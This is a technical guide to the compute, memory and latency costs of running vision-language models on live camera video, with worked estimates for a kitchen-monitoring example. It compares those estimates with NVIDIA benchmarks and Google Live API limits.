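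Models can answer wrongly even when the frames contain the evidence they need. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9 per cent of the questions correctly at one frame per second and 38.3 per cent at five, but slightly fewer at eight and 16 than at five. People answered 84 per cent of a sample correctly. On questions where reviewers judged that eight frames per second showed everything needed, four open-weight models still answered only 21 to 32 per cent correctly.

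*FastBench* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit from denser sampling. The score of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters rose from 32.9 per cent at two frames per second to 44.6 per cent at 24. The benchmark excludes every question that a model could answer at two frames per second, so the gain applies to fast events and would be smaller for ordinary footage. The gain also levelled off, because a limited context holds fewer seconds of video at a higher frame rate.

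More frames can make a model perform worse. In *LazySloth* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters scored 47.0 per cent on one set of short clips at one frame per second and 11.5 per cent when it received every frame. The clips fitted easily into the context window, so lack of space doesn't explain the drop. Gemma 4 E4B stayed about level in the same comparison. A buyer should therefore treat the formula's minimum as a starting point and test the chosen model at that rate and at a few rates above and below it.

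If nobody has timed the events, published guidelines give a rough first guess at the frame rate. *DynFrame* (2026) uses one to two frames per second for static scenes, three to four for general activities such as step-by-step cooking, and five to six for rapid actions such as catching a ball. These figures come from instructions for labelling training data that capped the rate at six, so they don't show that six is enough for every fast action. A better check is to play typical footage to a person at lower and lower frame rates. When the person can no longer tell whether the salt went in, the frames probably no longer contain the answer.

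The person will need far more than six for some patterns. *Time Blindness* (2025) tested three people and four models on videos whose content is visible only through motion. The people scored above 95 per cent at 20 to 30 frames per second, 59.4 per cent at 10 and zero at one. The models scored zero at every rate, so a higher frame rate did not help them.

### Choosing the resolution

The minimum resolution depends on the smallest detail the model needs to see. Suppose the frame of 448×448 pixels covers 1.2 metres of worktop. Each pixel then covers 2.7 millimetres, so 8-millimetre digits on an oven dial are only three pixels high. If the model needs digits to be about ten pixels high to read them, the frame has to be roughly 1,536 pixels across. With NVIDIA's settings, that comes to 1,152 tokens per frame and 9,216 per second, almost 12 times as many as before. Doubling the width and height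 of a frame quadruples the tokens, whereas doubling the frame rate only doubles them.

Moving a camera closer usually takes fewer tokens than raising the resolution. A second camera that covers only the 35 centimetres around the dial would give the digits the same ten pixels in a 448-pixel frame. The dial changes slowly, so one frame per second is enough and adds 98 tokens per second. Together, the two cameras need 882 tokens per second, less than a tenth of what the single high-resolution stream needs.

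The number of tokens also doesn't always change with the number of pixels. By default, Keras' *Qwen3_5VideoConverter*, which prepares video for the newer Qwen3.5 models, enlarges any frame with fewer than 65,536 pixels, the area of a 256×256 square. Shrinking a frame below that size loses detail without saving tokens. Gemini caps the number of tokens per frame, so a higher-resolution camera doesn't increase the count, but fine detail may be lost. Google recommends 70 tokens per frame for most action recognition and description, and 280 only for dense text or small details.

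When the number of tokens per second is fixed, raising the frame rate means lowering the resolution. At Gemini's rates, a second of video with sound uses 560 tokens at eight low-resolution frames per second and 548 at two high-resolution frames per second. The first setting is better for noticing the pinch of salt, and the second is better for reading the recipe card beside the pot.

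## Calculating the processing needed per second of video

The processing a video stream needs per second is the number of tokens per second multiplied by the computation per token. Many estimates count only the computation from the language model's parameters, which gives a usable first figure. Attention, the vision encoder and the output can each add from a few per cent of that figure to many times it, depending on the model and how much video it keeps in context.

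### The formula, term by term

**FLOP per second ≈ 2P(r + o) + 4LWS(r + o) + 2Ep**

*P* is the number of active parameters, *r* the number of video tokens per second and *o* the number of output tokens per second. *L* is the number of layers in the language model, *W* the width of its attention step, and *S* the number of earlier tokens it keeps. *E* is the number of parameters in the vision encoder, and *p* the number of image patches it processes per second.

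NVIDIA's camera system, for example, has a language model with 8 billion parameters that receives 784 video tokens per second, so computation with its parameters takes 2 × 8 billion × 784 = 12.5 trillion FLOP per second. This leaves out small operations such as normalisation. *Inference Arithmetic* estimates that matrix multiplications in Llama 70B, a large open-weight model, take about 8,000 times as much computation as all other operations except attention.

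Even 8 billion parameters is a little too high. With the dimensions that *Cosmos 3* gives for the model, each of its 36 layers has about 193 million parameters, so the layers have 6.9 billion in total. Most of the remaining parameters are in the tables that convert between words and lists of numbers, and processing a video token hardly uses these tables. Using 8 billion therefore overstates this term by about 15 per cent, which is less than the other uncertainties in the estimate.

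For **attention**, How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* counts 12 FLOP per layer for each pair of tokens and each unit of width during training. Running a trained model takes a third of that, which is the 4 in the formula. With 36 layers and a width of 4,096, each new token takes 0.59 million FLOP per kept token. Attention therefore takes as much computing as the parameters at about 27,000 kept tokens, or 35 seconds of video.

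| Video kept | Tokens kept | Attention (trillion FLOP/s) | Attention and parameters (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 10-second chunks | 3,920 on average | 1.8 | 14 |
| 35 seconds | 27,000 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 5.6 minutes | 262,000 | 121 | 134 |
| 1 hour | 2.8 million | 1,305 | 1,318 |

The first row uses half a chunk because a token relates only to the tokens before it, and the first token in a chunk has none. The third row is the longest context that NVIDIA's *cosmos3-nano-reasoner* lists for the model, so the last row is hypothetical. After an hour, attention would take about 100 times as much work as the parameters. Testing a system on ten-second clips will reveal almost none of the attention work it will need as the context grows.

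The **vision encoder** has far fewer parameters than the language model but processes more items. In this design four patches become one token, so the encoder processes 3,136 patches per second. With the 543 million parameters reported for the sister model's encoder, it needs 3.4 trillion FLOP per second, or 27 per cent of the computation for the language model's parameters. The formula leaves out attention between patches, which adds little computation at this resolution but grows quickly with larger frames.

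This 27 per cent depends on the size of the language model. An encoder of the same size would add about 2 per cent to the processing for a language model with 100 billion active parameters. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* also describes a version with 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active, for which the encoder would add 72 per cent. If the language model has fewer than about 2.2 billion active parameters, the encoder needs more processing than the language model's parameters do.

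Generating the output usually adds little arithmetic. A 100-token caption every ten seconds comes to ten tokens per second and adds 0.16 trillion FLOP per second, about 1 per cent. But NVIDIA recommends allowing at least 4,096 tokens for reasoning answers, and an answer of that length for every ten-second chunk would add about half as much work as reading the video. It would also take far longer to generate than you would expect from the FLOP count.

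For yes/no alerts on separate ten-second chunks, the terms add up to 17.8 trillion FLOP per second of video, 42 per cent more than the parameter term alone.

### Three worked cases

The three cases below cover only the language model's parameters, so that they are easy to compare.

1. **8 billion parameters at 784 tokens per second:** 2 × 8 billion × 784 = 12.5 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.3 × 10¹³.
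2. **100 billion active parameters at one 258-token frame per second:** 2 × 100 billion × 258 = 51.6 trillion FLOP/s, or about 5 × 10¹³.
3. **The same model at 30 frames per second:** 2 × 100 billion × 7,740 = 1,548 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁵.

The parameter counts are assumptions. Good evidence supports the 8 billion in the first case, as the comparison with NVIDIA's measurements explains. The 100 billion is a round number for a large commercial model. The rate of 258 tokens per frame comes from Gemini, but Google doesn't publish how many active parameters Gemini has, so the second and third cases are not estimates of the computing Gemini uses. Open models often have fewer than 100 billion active parameters, and the cloud company Vultr tested several with 3 billion to 40 billion. At 37 billion, the figure for DeepSeek's model, the second case would need 19 trillion FLOP per second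 instead of 52 trillion.

Attention also increases the processing much faster in the third case than in the second. If the large model has a width of 8,192, attention needs as much processing as the parameters do once the model keeps about 65,000 tokens. The second case, at one frame per second, reaches that point after four minutes, and the third, at 30 frames per second, reaches it after eight and a half seconds. A third-case system that keeps even ten seconds of video therefore needs more than twice the 1,548 trillion operations.

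### Peak speed, number precision and utilisation

AI models mostly run on graphics processors, or GPUs. A GPU's peak speed is the speed it would reach if all its arithmetic units worked all the time. It depends on the precision of the numbers the GPU processes. The BF16 format stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and NVFP4 in 4. With fewer bits, the chip can perform more operations per second, but coarser rounding may make the model less accurate.

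NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100, a GPU from 2022, lists an FP8 peak of 3,958 trillion FLOP per second for the faster version. According to a footnote, this figure assumes sparsity, a method in which the chip skips parameters that are zero. Sparsity helps only if someone has first set some of the model's parameters to zero in a suitable pattern. For an ordinary model, the peak is half as high, at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second.

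For its current Rubin GPU, NVIDIA lists 4,000 trillion operations per second at BF16 and 17,500 trillion at FP8, both without sparsity, and 50,000 trillion at NVFP4 with sparsity. The highest figure is 12.5 times the lowest, so a workload's share of a Rubin chip means little without the precision. A buyer can't always choose the fastest option. For example, NVIDIA says it has tested the Cosmos3 Nano Reasoner only at BF16.

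| Case | Share of H100 peak (FP8) | Share of Rubin peak (FP8) | Share of Rubin at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 784 tokens/s | 0.6% | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| 100 billion, 1 frame/s | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 100 billion, 30 frames/s | 78% | 9% | 22% |

The last column allows for utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. The research group EleutherAI calculates how long a job takes by dividing the amount of work by the hardware's actual speed, and this section uses the same method. The column assumes 40 per cent utilisation because NVIDIA's measurements on an older chip imply between 30 and 46 per cent. At 40 per cent, the third case needs two H100s.

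Utilisation falls when the chip has to wait for parameters to arrive from memory. At FP8 each parameter takes up one byte, and an H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second. In the time it takes to fetch one parameter, the chip can do that parameter's calculations for about 295 tokens. If the chip processes fewer tokens than this in one pass, some of its arithmetic units sit idle. For Rubin the threshold is about 456 tokens, because its arithmetic is nearly nine times as fast as the H100's but its memory is less than six times as fast. Rubin may therefore need larger batches to reach 40 per cent utilisation.

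A single frame of 258 tokens is below both thresholds, so a service that processed one camera frame by frame would leave part of the chip's capacity unused. The service can avoid this by combining frames from several cameras or by collecting frames into chunks, though chunks mean a longer wait. Models with many experts need even larger batches because each expert receives only some of the tokens.

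Speeds measured on chatbots are a poor guide to utilisation for video. Vultr measured 9,415 tokens per second per GPU for a model with 3 billion active parameters and 546 for one with 37 billion. These speeds correspond to 56 trillion and 40 trillion FLOP per second, less than 3 per cent of the peak of an H100, even though Vultr used a newer chip. The figures probably cover mainly tokens that the models wrote, whereas a model processing live video mostly reads tokens.

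The small percentages in the table also understate the hardware a camera needs unless many cameras share the chip. A kitchen with one camera might use 0.7 per cent of a Rubin's arithmetic capacity, but the chip's memory would still have to hold the whole model.

### Comparing the estimate with NVIDIA's measurements

NVIDIA measured how many live streams one GPU could handle. For each ten-second chunk, the model either answered a yes-or-no question (an alert) or wrote a 100-token caption. The best results were 51 streams for alerts and 33 for captions.

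These results appear to belong to the H100. NVIDIA tested four GPUs, and the results follow the order in which it lists them. It also reports memory use for the first two sets of results but had no such data for the DGX Spark or the AGX Thor, which leaves the H100 and the RTX Pro 6000 SE for those two sets. With a single stream, writing a caption instead of one word took 0.65 seconds longer on the first GPU and 1.5 seconds longer on the second, which fits the first being the H100, since its memory is faster.

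| GPU, matched by order | Alert streams | Average alert delay | Caption streams | Average caption delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 51 | 3.6 s | 33 | 4.8 s |
| RTX Pro 6000 SE | 33 | 3.4 s | 18 | 6.4 s |
| DGX Spark | 2 | 4.1 s | 1 | 8.6 s |
| AGX Thor | 3 | 6.5 s | 1 | 7.6 s |

The number 33 appears twice in the table, for captions on the H100 and for alerts on the RTX Pro 6000 SE, so it is easy to quote for the wrong GPU. NVIDIA's *RTVI-VLM Performance* reports the results for all four GPUs.

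Cosmos3-Nano has 16 billion parameters in two sets of 8 billion, one for understanding and one for generating images, video, sound and actions. The model doesn't use the second set when it answers in text, so *P* is 8 billion.

It is less clear which model NVIDIA measured. One version of the benchmark names the Cosmos3 Nano Reasoner throughout. Another gives the same stream counts but ends with a note naming CR2-8B, which NVIDIA's index of benchmarks identifies as the older Cosmos Reason 2. The test used FP8 and release 3.2 of the software. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the default in release 3.2.0 was an FP8 version of Cosmos Reason 2, while the Cosmos3 Nano version listed there used BF16. The figures may therefore come from the older model. The comparison works for either model because both language models have about 8 billion parameters, though the details of attention and the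 encoder could differ.

| Estimate for one H100 at FP8 | Alert streams |
|---|---|
| Language model's parameters only, at peak speed | 158 |
| With attention added | 138 |
| With the vision encoder added | 111 |
| The same at 40% utilisation | 44 |
| Measured by NVIDIA | 51 |

The 51 measured streams are 46 per cent of the 111 possible at peak speed. No correct measurement can exceed the peak, and a gap of this size is believable for a working system. The result doesn't prove that the formula is exact, because the 40 per cent figure already took NVIDIA's results into account.

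Part of the gap may come from the hardware assumptions. NVIDIA doesn't specify which version of the H100 it used, and the slower one has an FP8 peak of 1,513 trillion operations per second, which would lower the limit from 111 streams to 85. Developers also often leave the vision encoder at BF16 when they convert the rest of a model to FP8, which would lower the limit on the faster H100 to 93 streams.

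At peak speed, an H100 could do the arithmetic for one chunk in 0.09 seconds. With just one stream, NVIDIA measured 0.58 seconds between the chunk being ready and the answer. The difference is probably work that the formula doesn't count, such as decompressing the video, resizing frames and moving data.

A later result supports the same conclusion. According to NVIDIA's *Video Analytics AI Agents*, removing 80 per cent of tokens as redundant allowed only 46 per cent more streams on the same GPU. The language model accounts for about four-fifths of the FLOPs, so the number of streams would have nearly tripled if time were proportional to FLOPs. The smaller gain suggests that processing tokens in the language model took up only about 40 per cent of the time that limited the number of streams. This estimate is rough because NVIDIA doesn't give the test conditions for the two figures, and selecting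 the tokens also takes time.

FLOP counts also leave out the delay from writing tokens one after another. Captions need about 1 per cent more arithmetic than alerts, but the H100 can handle 35 per cent fewer streams because the model has to write 100 tokens in sequence. At 33 caption streams, the H100 reaches about 30 per cent of its peak speed. Assuming 40 per cent would give an estimate of 44 streams, which is a third too high.

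NVIDIA also reports "GPU core" use of 94.8 per cent for 51 alert streams. Figures of this kind usually show how much of the time the chip was running something, including calculations that use only part of it. A chip can therefore be busy 95 per cent of the time and still do less than half the arithmetic it is capable of, which would be consistent with the 46 per cent.

The estimate would be much too optimistic for the smaller machines. NVIDIA advertises up to 2,070 trillion FLOP per second at FP4 for the Thor series. If that assumes sparsity, and if FP8 runs at half the speed of FP4, the FP8 peak for an ordinary model is about 518 trillion. That would be enough for 29 alert streams, but NVIDIA measured three, about a tenth as many. Someone who planned a small home machine using a data-centre GPU's utilisation figure would expect it to handle about four times as many cameras as it could.

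The delays in the table don't include the wait for a chunk to finish. If milk boils over halfway through a chunk, the H100's alert comes 8.6 seconds later at full load, or 5.6 seconds later with one stream. The DGX Spark has less spare capacity, since it needs 8.6 seconds to caption each ten-second chunk from one camera. With a second camera, its average delay rises to 27 seconds.

Running at the measured maximum is risky because an overloaded system may fail without an obvious error. According to the release notes, it drops chunks of video and may return empty captions while the connection stays active. NVIDIA advises staying 10 to 15 per cent below the maximum, or 43 to 45 alert streams on an H100.

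The formula can also show that a benchmark is misleading. In tests with recorded files, NVIDIA reports 20.25 alert requests per second on the H100. If each request were a new ten-second clip, the chip would be processing video 200 times faster than real time. That would take about 3,600 trillion FLOP per second, 1.8 times the chip's peak without sparsity. The RTX Pro 6000 SE, a slower chip, reached 29 requests per second. The test probably sent the same clip repeatedly, which let the software reuse earlier results. NVIDIA's figure for a one-hour file is a better guide for buyers. The system processed the file in 108 seconds, 33 times faster than real time, at about 30 per cent of peak speed.

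### Common errors

Using total instead of active parameters doubles the estimated processing for Cosmos3 Nano. The mistake is easy to make because Jetson AI Lab's *Cosmos3 Nano* describes the reasoning model as 16B. At peak speed and without the encoder, the calculation gives 158 streams per H100 with the correct parameter count and 79 with 16 billion. The measured figure is 51. The wrong count comes closer only because overestimating the work partly offsets overestimating the speed.

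Calculating with peak speed instead of achieved speed overestimates how many streams the hardware can process. Using the advertised H100 speed, which assumes sparsity, and counting only the language model's parameters gives 316 alert streams, six times the number NVIDIA measured.

Leaving out the encoder lowers the estimate for NVIDIA's system by about a fifth. The error grows if the system removes tokens after the encoder has produced them. With four-fifths of the tokens removed, the encoder accounts for more than half of the remaining processing, which an estimate based only on the language model would miss.

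Processing the same frames repeatedly can cause an even larger error. Suppose the kitchen system sends the last 60 seconds of video to the 8-billion-parameter model every second and asks whether the milk is rising. Each frame then goes through the model 60 times. The language model reads 47,040 tokens per second instead of 784, and with attention and the encoder the total is about 1,600 trillion FLOP per second. One camera would need 81 per cent of an H100's peak speed, more than the chip is likely to achieve.

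*Streaming TOM* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual alternative for live video, in which the model reads each frame once and reuses its KV cache. With the last minute kept in the cache, the same camera needs about 38 trillion FLOP per second, 43 times less. For a system that rereads video, the number of tokens per second has to be multiplied by the window length divided by the time between readings. A 60-second window read every ten seconds gives a factor of six. The processing for attention also has to be recalculated, because each reading covers a longer context than a single chunk.

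## Calculating memory and delay for a continuous stream

In the last example, reading each frame once and reusing the KV cache cut the arithmetic for the kitchen camera's video by a factor of 43. But the GPU has to keep the cache in memory for as long as the model may need the video, and the cache grows every second.

### The size of the KV cache

The memory needed for one token is:

**bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number**

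The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Attention makes its comparisons in several parallel parts called heads, and the head size is how many numbers a key or value has in each head. The 8-billion-parameter design in NVIDIA's camera system has 36 layers, eight key-value heads and a head size of 128. With 2-byte numbers, each token takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes. At 300 tokens per second, roughly Gemini's rate for high-resolution video with sound, the cache for an hour of video takes about 160 gigabytes.

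That is twice the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, and the model's parameters, at two bytes each, take up 16 of those 80 gigabytes. The next table shows how long the remaining memory lasts on an H100 and on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, made for robots and other devices.

| Tokens per second | Cache per hour | Time to fill an H100 | Time to fill an AGX Orin |
|---|---|---|---|
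| 98 | 52 GB | 74 min | 18 min |
| 300 | 159 GB | 24 min | 6 min |
| 784 | 416 GB | 9 min | 2 min |
| 7,772 | 4,126 GB | 56 s | 14 s |

On the H100, this model would reach its limit of 262,000 tokens before the memory was full. On the Orin, memory runs out first.

The number of heads is easy to get wrong. This model has 32 heads for queries, the numbers that a new token uses to search the earlier ones, but groups of four share one set of keys and values, so the formula needs 8. Entering 32 would give 637 gigabytes per hour, four times the correct figure. The number of bytes also needs checking, because a system with FP8 parameters may still store its cache in 16 bits. The section "Choosing a way to reduce the processing" covers ways to shrink the cache or move older entries off the GPU. *Going Down Memory Lane* (Agarwal, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does the latter.

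Cameras can share a model's parameters, but each needs its own cache. In NVIDIA's test, the cache for a ten-second chunk takes up 1.2 gigabytes, so even 51 chunks at once would fit on an H100. If each camera kept 5.6 minutes of video, its cache would take up 39 gigabytes. With FP8 parameters, the H100 would have enough memory for only one such camera, although at 40 per cent utilisation it could do the arithmetic for five.

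### Why each new frame takes longer

As the cache grows, attention takes more computation per frame. *TaRo* (Lee, Prabhune and colleagues, 2026) timed this on an H100 with two small models and video sampled at two frames per second. The table shows the language model's time per frame, in milliseconds, for one of the paper's two sets of videos.

| Model | Tokens in the cache | Full attention | Exact search | TaRo |
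|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion parameters | Under 8,000 | 49.7 | 16.3 | 18.8 |
| | 16,000–24,000 | 68.4 | 30.0 | 19.0 |
| | 30,000 or more | 97.1 | 40.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | Under 4,000 | 36.4 | 11.8 | 15.9 |
| | 8,000–12,000 | 43.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| | 15,000 or more | 61.8 | 18.7 | 17.5 |

Exact search still compares each new token with the whole history, but then uses only the 128 best matches. TaRo mostly reuses candidates it found for the same part of an earlier frame, which keeps the time nearly constant. It doesn't save memory, because it stores the full cache.

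With full attention, the time per frame for LLaVA-OneVision almost doubles within the first 77 seconds of video.

The absolute times are a weaker guide because the full-attention software was probably inefficient. Exact search makes the same comparisons as full attention but takes less than half as long. By the formula in the previous section, the arithmetic for one LLaVA-OneVision frame would take less than a millisecond at the H100's peak speed, even with 30,000 tokens in the cache. Someone planning a system would do better to measure how its own software slows down than to scale up these times.

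The vision encoder adds a fixed delay per frame. Lee and colleagues' timings with and without the encoder differ by about 6 milliseconds for LLaVA-OneVision and 25 milliseconds for Qwen2.5-VL. With TaRo, Qwen2.5-VL's encoder therefore takes longer than its language model. The timings don't include decompressing the video, processing a question or writing an answer.

*V-Rex* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a design for a video chip, breaks down the delay for a whole exchange on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. The model had 8 billion parameters and 80,000 tokens already in the cache. The exchange consisted of 26 frames, a 25-token question and a 39-token answer. Prefill took 83 per cent of the total time.

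Two features of the set-up limit how useful that figure is to a buyer. First, the system kept its cache in the computer's main memory, and retrieving it accounted for 74 per cent of the prefill time. The A100 reads its own memory at 1,935 gigabytes per second, but its link to main memory carries only 32. A cache of 80,000 tokens is about 10 gigabytes for this model, so reading all of it takes about 5 milliseconds from the GPU's memory and about 330 over the link. Second, the 83 per cent includes all 26 frames, and a live system would have read most of them before the question arrived, so the figure measures the work prefill causes rather than the time the user waits.

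### Why writing speed depends on memory

A chip running an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter moves 16 gigabytes from memory for each token it writes, but does only 16 billion operations. According to Kim and colleagues, the AGX Orin can fetch 204.8 gigabytes per second and perform 54 trillion operations per second. Fetching therefore takes 78 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.3 milliseconds, so a chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory speed would write hardly any faster.

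V-Rex exists only as a simulation, but its results fit this calculation. The small version has the same memory speed as the Orin and takes 89 to 97 milliseconds per token. The server version has the same memory speed as an A100, which sets a minimum of 8 milliseconds per token, and it takes 14 to 15 milliseconds.

A long history also slows the model's replies. For each token it generates, an H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to fetch the parameters and another 11.5 to fetch a cache of 262,000 tokens. A 50-token reply would then take at least 0.82 seconds, compared with 0.24 at the start of the session. At 300 tokens per second, the cache becomes larger than the parameters after six minutes. Grouping users into a batch lets them share the time spent fetching the parameters, but the GPU must still fetch each user's cache separately.

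### A delay budget for one spoken answer

Suppose the cook asks "Has the milk started to rise?" and waits for a spoken reply. The delay budget below covers the time from the end of the question to the first sound of the answer.

Before the model can answer, the system has to decide that the cook has finished speaking. VideoSDK, a supplier of software for voice and video apps, says this takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds with Gemini's default settings and 0.4 seconds when tuned. The forum post *Gemini Live Native latency increases over session (real-time translation)* describes capturing audio in pieces of 20 to 40 milliseconds, with a buffer of about 20. The times for the network and speech synthesis are assumptions, which readers should replace with measurements from their own systems.

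| Stage | Milliseconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Audio capture and buffer | 60 | A developer's settings |
| Waiting for the end of speech | 400 | Tuned setting |
| Network, both directions | 100 | Assumption |
| Encoding the newest frame | 25 | Derived from TaRo's timings, Qwen2.5-VL |
| Prefill of the newest frame | 62 | Measured for TaRo, full attention |
| Prefill of the question | 15 | Estimated as one pass through the model |
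| Decoding the first ten tokens | 150 | Simulated for V-Rex, server version |
| Starting speech synthesis | 200 | Assumption |
| **Total** | **1,012** | |

These values come from different models and chips, so the total is only a rough guide. The four stages that run the model take 252 milliseconds, a quarter of the delay, so making the model twice as fast would save 126 milliseconds. Leaving the end-of-speech setting at its default would add more than a second and bring the total to between 2.1 and 2.6 seconds. Some newer models process the stream in 200-millisecond steps and don't need to wait for a fixed period of silence (see "Making a model respond at the right moment").

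The budget includes only the first ten tokens because the model writes much faster than people speak. At 15 milliseconds per token, it produces about 67 tokens per second, while ordinary speech uses three or four, so the rest of the answer is ready long before it has to be played.

Sampling can also make the answer out of date. At one frame per second, the newest frame may be a second old when the question ends. The answer may then describe the milk as it was before it started to rise, although the cook doesn't wait any longer for it.

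### How a backlog forms and how it shows

The budget assumes that the system has already processed all the earlier video. To keep up, the system must process each segment of video in no more time than the segment lasts (Fan, Parikh and colleagues, 2026, *StreamAhead*).

A system may meet the condition at first and fail it later, because attention slows down as the cache grows. Suppose LLaVA-OneVision runs with full attention at 15 frames per second, which leaves 67 milliseconds for each frame. By Lee and colleagues' timings, the first frames take about 56 milliseconds each, including the encoder. After about five seconds of video, the cache passes 16,000 tokens and the time per frame rises to 74 milliseconds, so a backlog starts to form. Near the model's limit of 32,768 tokens, each frame takes about 103 milliseconds. Even if the system then drops old tokens to stay within the limit, every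 further minute of video adds about 33 seconds to the lag.

Questions can also cause backlogs, though shorter ones, because answering uses the same chip as processing the video. If an answer occupies the chip for 0.8 seconds, 0.8 seconds of unprocessed video pile up. A system that normally spends 80 per cent of its time on video clears this in about three seconds, while one that spends 95 per cent needs about 15. If the cook asks a question every ten seconds, the second system never catches up.

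A backlog makes the system's answers out of date. For example, the cook turns off the back burner, asks whether it is on, and hears "yes" because the system hasn't yet processed the frame that shows the change. A system that tries to catch up before answering will instead take longer and longer to start its reply. Fan and colleagues point out that most published times to the first token leave out this delay. They report that StreamAhead keeps up with 30 frames per second and starts 95 per cent of its answers within half a second. It does this by postponing part of the work on each segment until a question needs it.

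The most direct way to check whether a system is keeping up with a live stream is to log the time of the newest frame it has fully processed and compare that with the actual time. If the gap stays constant, the system is keeping up. If the gap grows briefly after each question and then shrinks again, the system has some spare capacity. If it grows steadily, the system is too slow. A buyer who can't see the logs could put a large digital clock in front of the camera and ask the model for the time at intervals over an hour.

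Delay can grow even when video isn't piling up. The developer who wrote the forum post about translation saw the delay rise from about 0.3 seconds to between 1.2 and 1.4 seconds within a few minutes, then return to normal after a restart. The local buffers stayed steady, which suggests that the delay came from Google's service. But at Google's rate of 25 tokens per second, five minutes of sound add only 7,500 tokens, far too few to slow a model by a second according to the calculations above. The cause is therefore probably something other than attention over a longer history.

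### The limits of Google's Live API

Google's Live API, a commercial service for live sound and video, has these constraints. According to Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the API takes one frame per second at a recommended 768×768 pixels, which makes it unsuitable for fast-changing video. This rate is too low to recognise the pinch of salt, which needs five frames per second. A connection lasts about ten minutes, after which the app has to reconnect and resume the session.

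The context window holds 128,000 tokens. Firebase's *Manage sessions for the Live API* gives the rates as 258 tokens per second for video and 25 for sound, close to Google's rate for uploaded video at high resolution. The same page says the window limits sessions without compression to about two minutes with video or 15 minutes with sound alone, but at those rates the window would take about 7.5 minutes to fill with video and sound, or 85 minutes with sound alone.

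| | Sound and video | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Documented tokens per second | 283 | 25 |
| Documented session limit | 2 min | 15 min |
| Tokens per second needed to fill 128,000 in that time | 1,067 | 142 |
| Time to fill 128,000 tokens at the documented rate | 7.5 min | 85 min |
| Time to fill 32,768 tokens at the documented rate | 1 min 56 s | 22 min |

The last row suggests a reason. An older version of Google Cloud's *Live API* documentation gives the same rates but a default window of 32,768 tokens, which video and sound together would fill in almost exactly two minutes. The limit for sound alone matches less closely, though the model's replies also take up space. A reply to Patrick_Shouse in *Error streaming live video using python Gemini Live API* gave the same two limits for Gemini 2.0. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* shows that the September 2025 preview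 still had a default of 32,000 tokens and that the December release raised it to 128,000.

The two-minute limit is therefore probably left over from the smaller window, but Google doesn't document the reason. Google Cloud's *Start and manage live sessions* still says that the service ends any session longer than two minutes. This page also covers Gemini 3.8 Live, which Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) announced on 15 September in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*.

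Developers' reports suggest that the documented token rates are correct and the time limits are not strict. In *Gemini Live 2.5 token counting*, ai-and-i logged 258 video tokens per second, whereas a two-minute limit would imply about a thousand. In *Gemini Live API*, sbenodiz reported sessions of 27 and 51 minutes without compression on a model from December 2025, and someone replied that the 15-minute limit is approximate. At 25 tokens per second, 51 minutes of sound would use 76,500 tokens, well within the larger window. No similar report covers video sessions, so it is safer to plan for two minutes and test whether longer sessions work.

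The number of tokens billed may not match this rate. ai-and-i expected to pay for about 0.93 million video tokens per hour and was charged for about 9 million. This may be because the service charges for the stored history again each time the model responds, but the discussion ended without an answer.

With compression turned on, a session can continue indefinitely, because the service drops or summarises the oldest material. By default, compression starts when the window is 80 per cent full and halves its contents. At 283 tokens per second, this first happens after about six minutes, leaving the most recent three, and then repeats every three minutes. If a user asked about salt that went into the soup seven minutes ago, the model would have at most a summary to work from.

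## Choosing a way to reduce the processing

Discarding old material, as Google's Live API does, is one way to reduce processing. A system can also save work earlier, before the language model reads a frame, or later, when a question arrives. The stage at which a method acts limits what it can save. For example, deleting old cache entries doesn't recover the computing used to create them.

### Dropping repeated content before the language model

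In a video of a kitchen, most of the picture stays the same from one frame to the next. StreamingTOM, developed by Chen and colleagues, uses this to cut every frame to the same small number of tokens. They tested it on LLaVA-OneVision, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and reduced the 196 tokens its encoder produces per frame to 50. The software compares each token with the one for the same place in the previous frame and labels it static or changed. It divides the 50 tokens between the two groups in proportion to their size, then merges similar static tokens and keeps the changed tokens to which the encoder gave the most attention.

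In a test with 64 frames, cutting the number of tokens 3.9-fold reduced the language model's reading time 3.6-fold, from 338 to 93 milliseconds. On Video-MME, a set of questions about complete recordings, the system scored 58.9 per cent with 40 tokens per frame, 59.9 with 50 and 59.3 with 60. LLaVA-OneVision alone scored 58.4, but it received only 32 frames per video, so the comparison doesn't show that dropping tokens improves understanding.

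The fixed budget can discard what changed. Suppose the cook's hand, adding salt, changes eight of the 196 tokens. The rule then keeps 47 or 48 tokens from the unchanged background and only two or three from the hand. The software also has to choose which tokens to keep before anyone asks about the salt.

A camera's compression already records what has changed. Formats such as H.264 store a complete picture from time to time. For the frames in between, they store how blocks of the picture moved and what still differs after the movement. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) describes a model that uses this data to choose its tokens. Its software adds up the bytes of the in-between frames and starts a new group of frames roughly each time the total reaches a quota, so stretches with more change get more groups. From each group, it takes one complete picture and packs the patches with the most movement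 and remaining difference into composite pictures.

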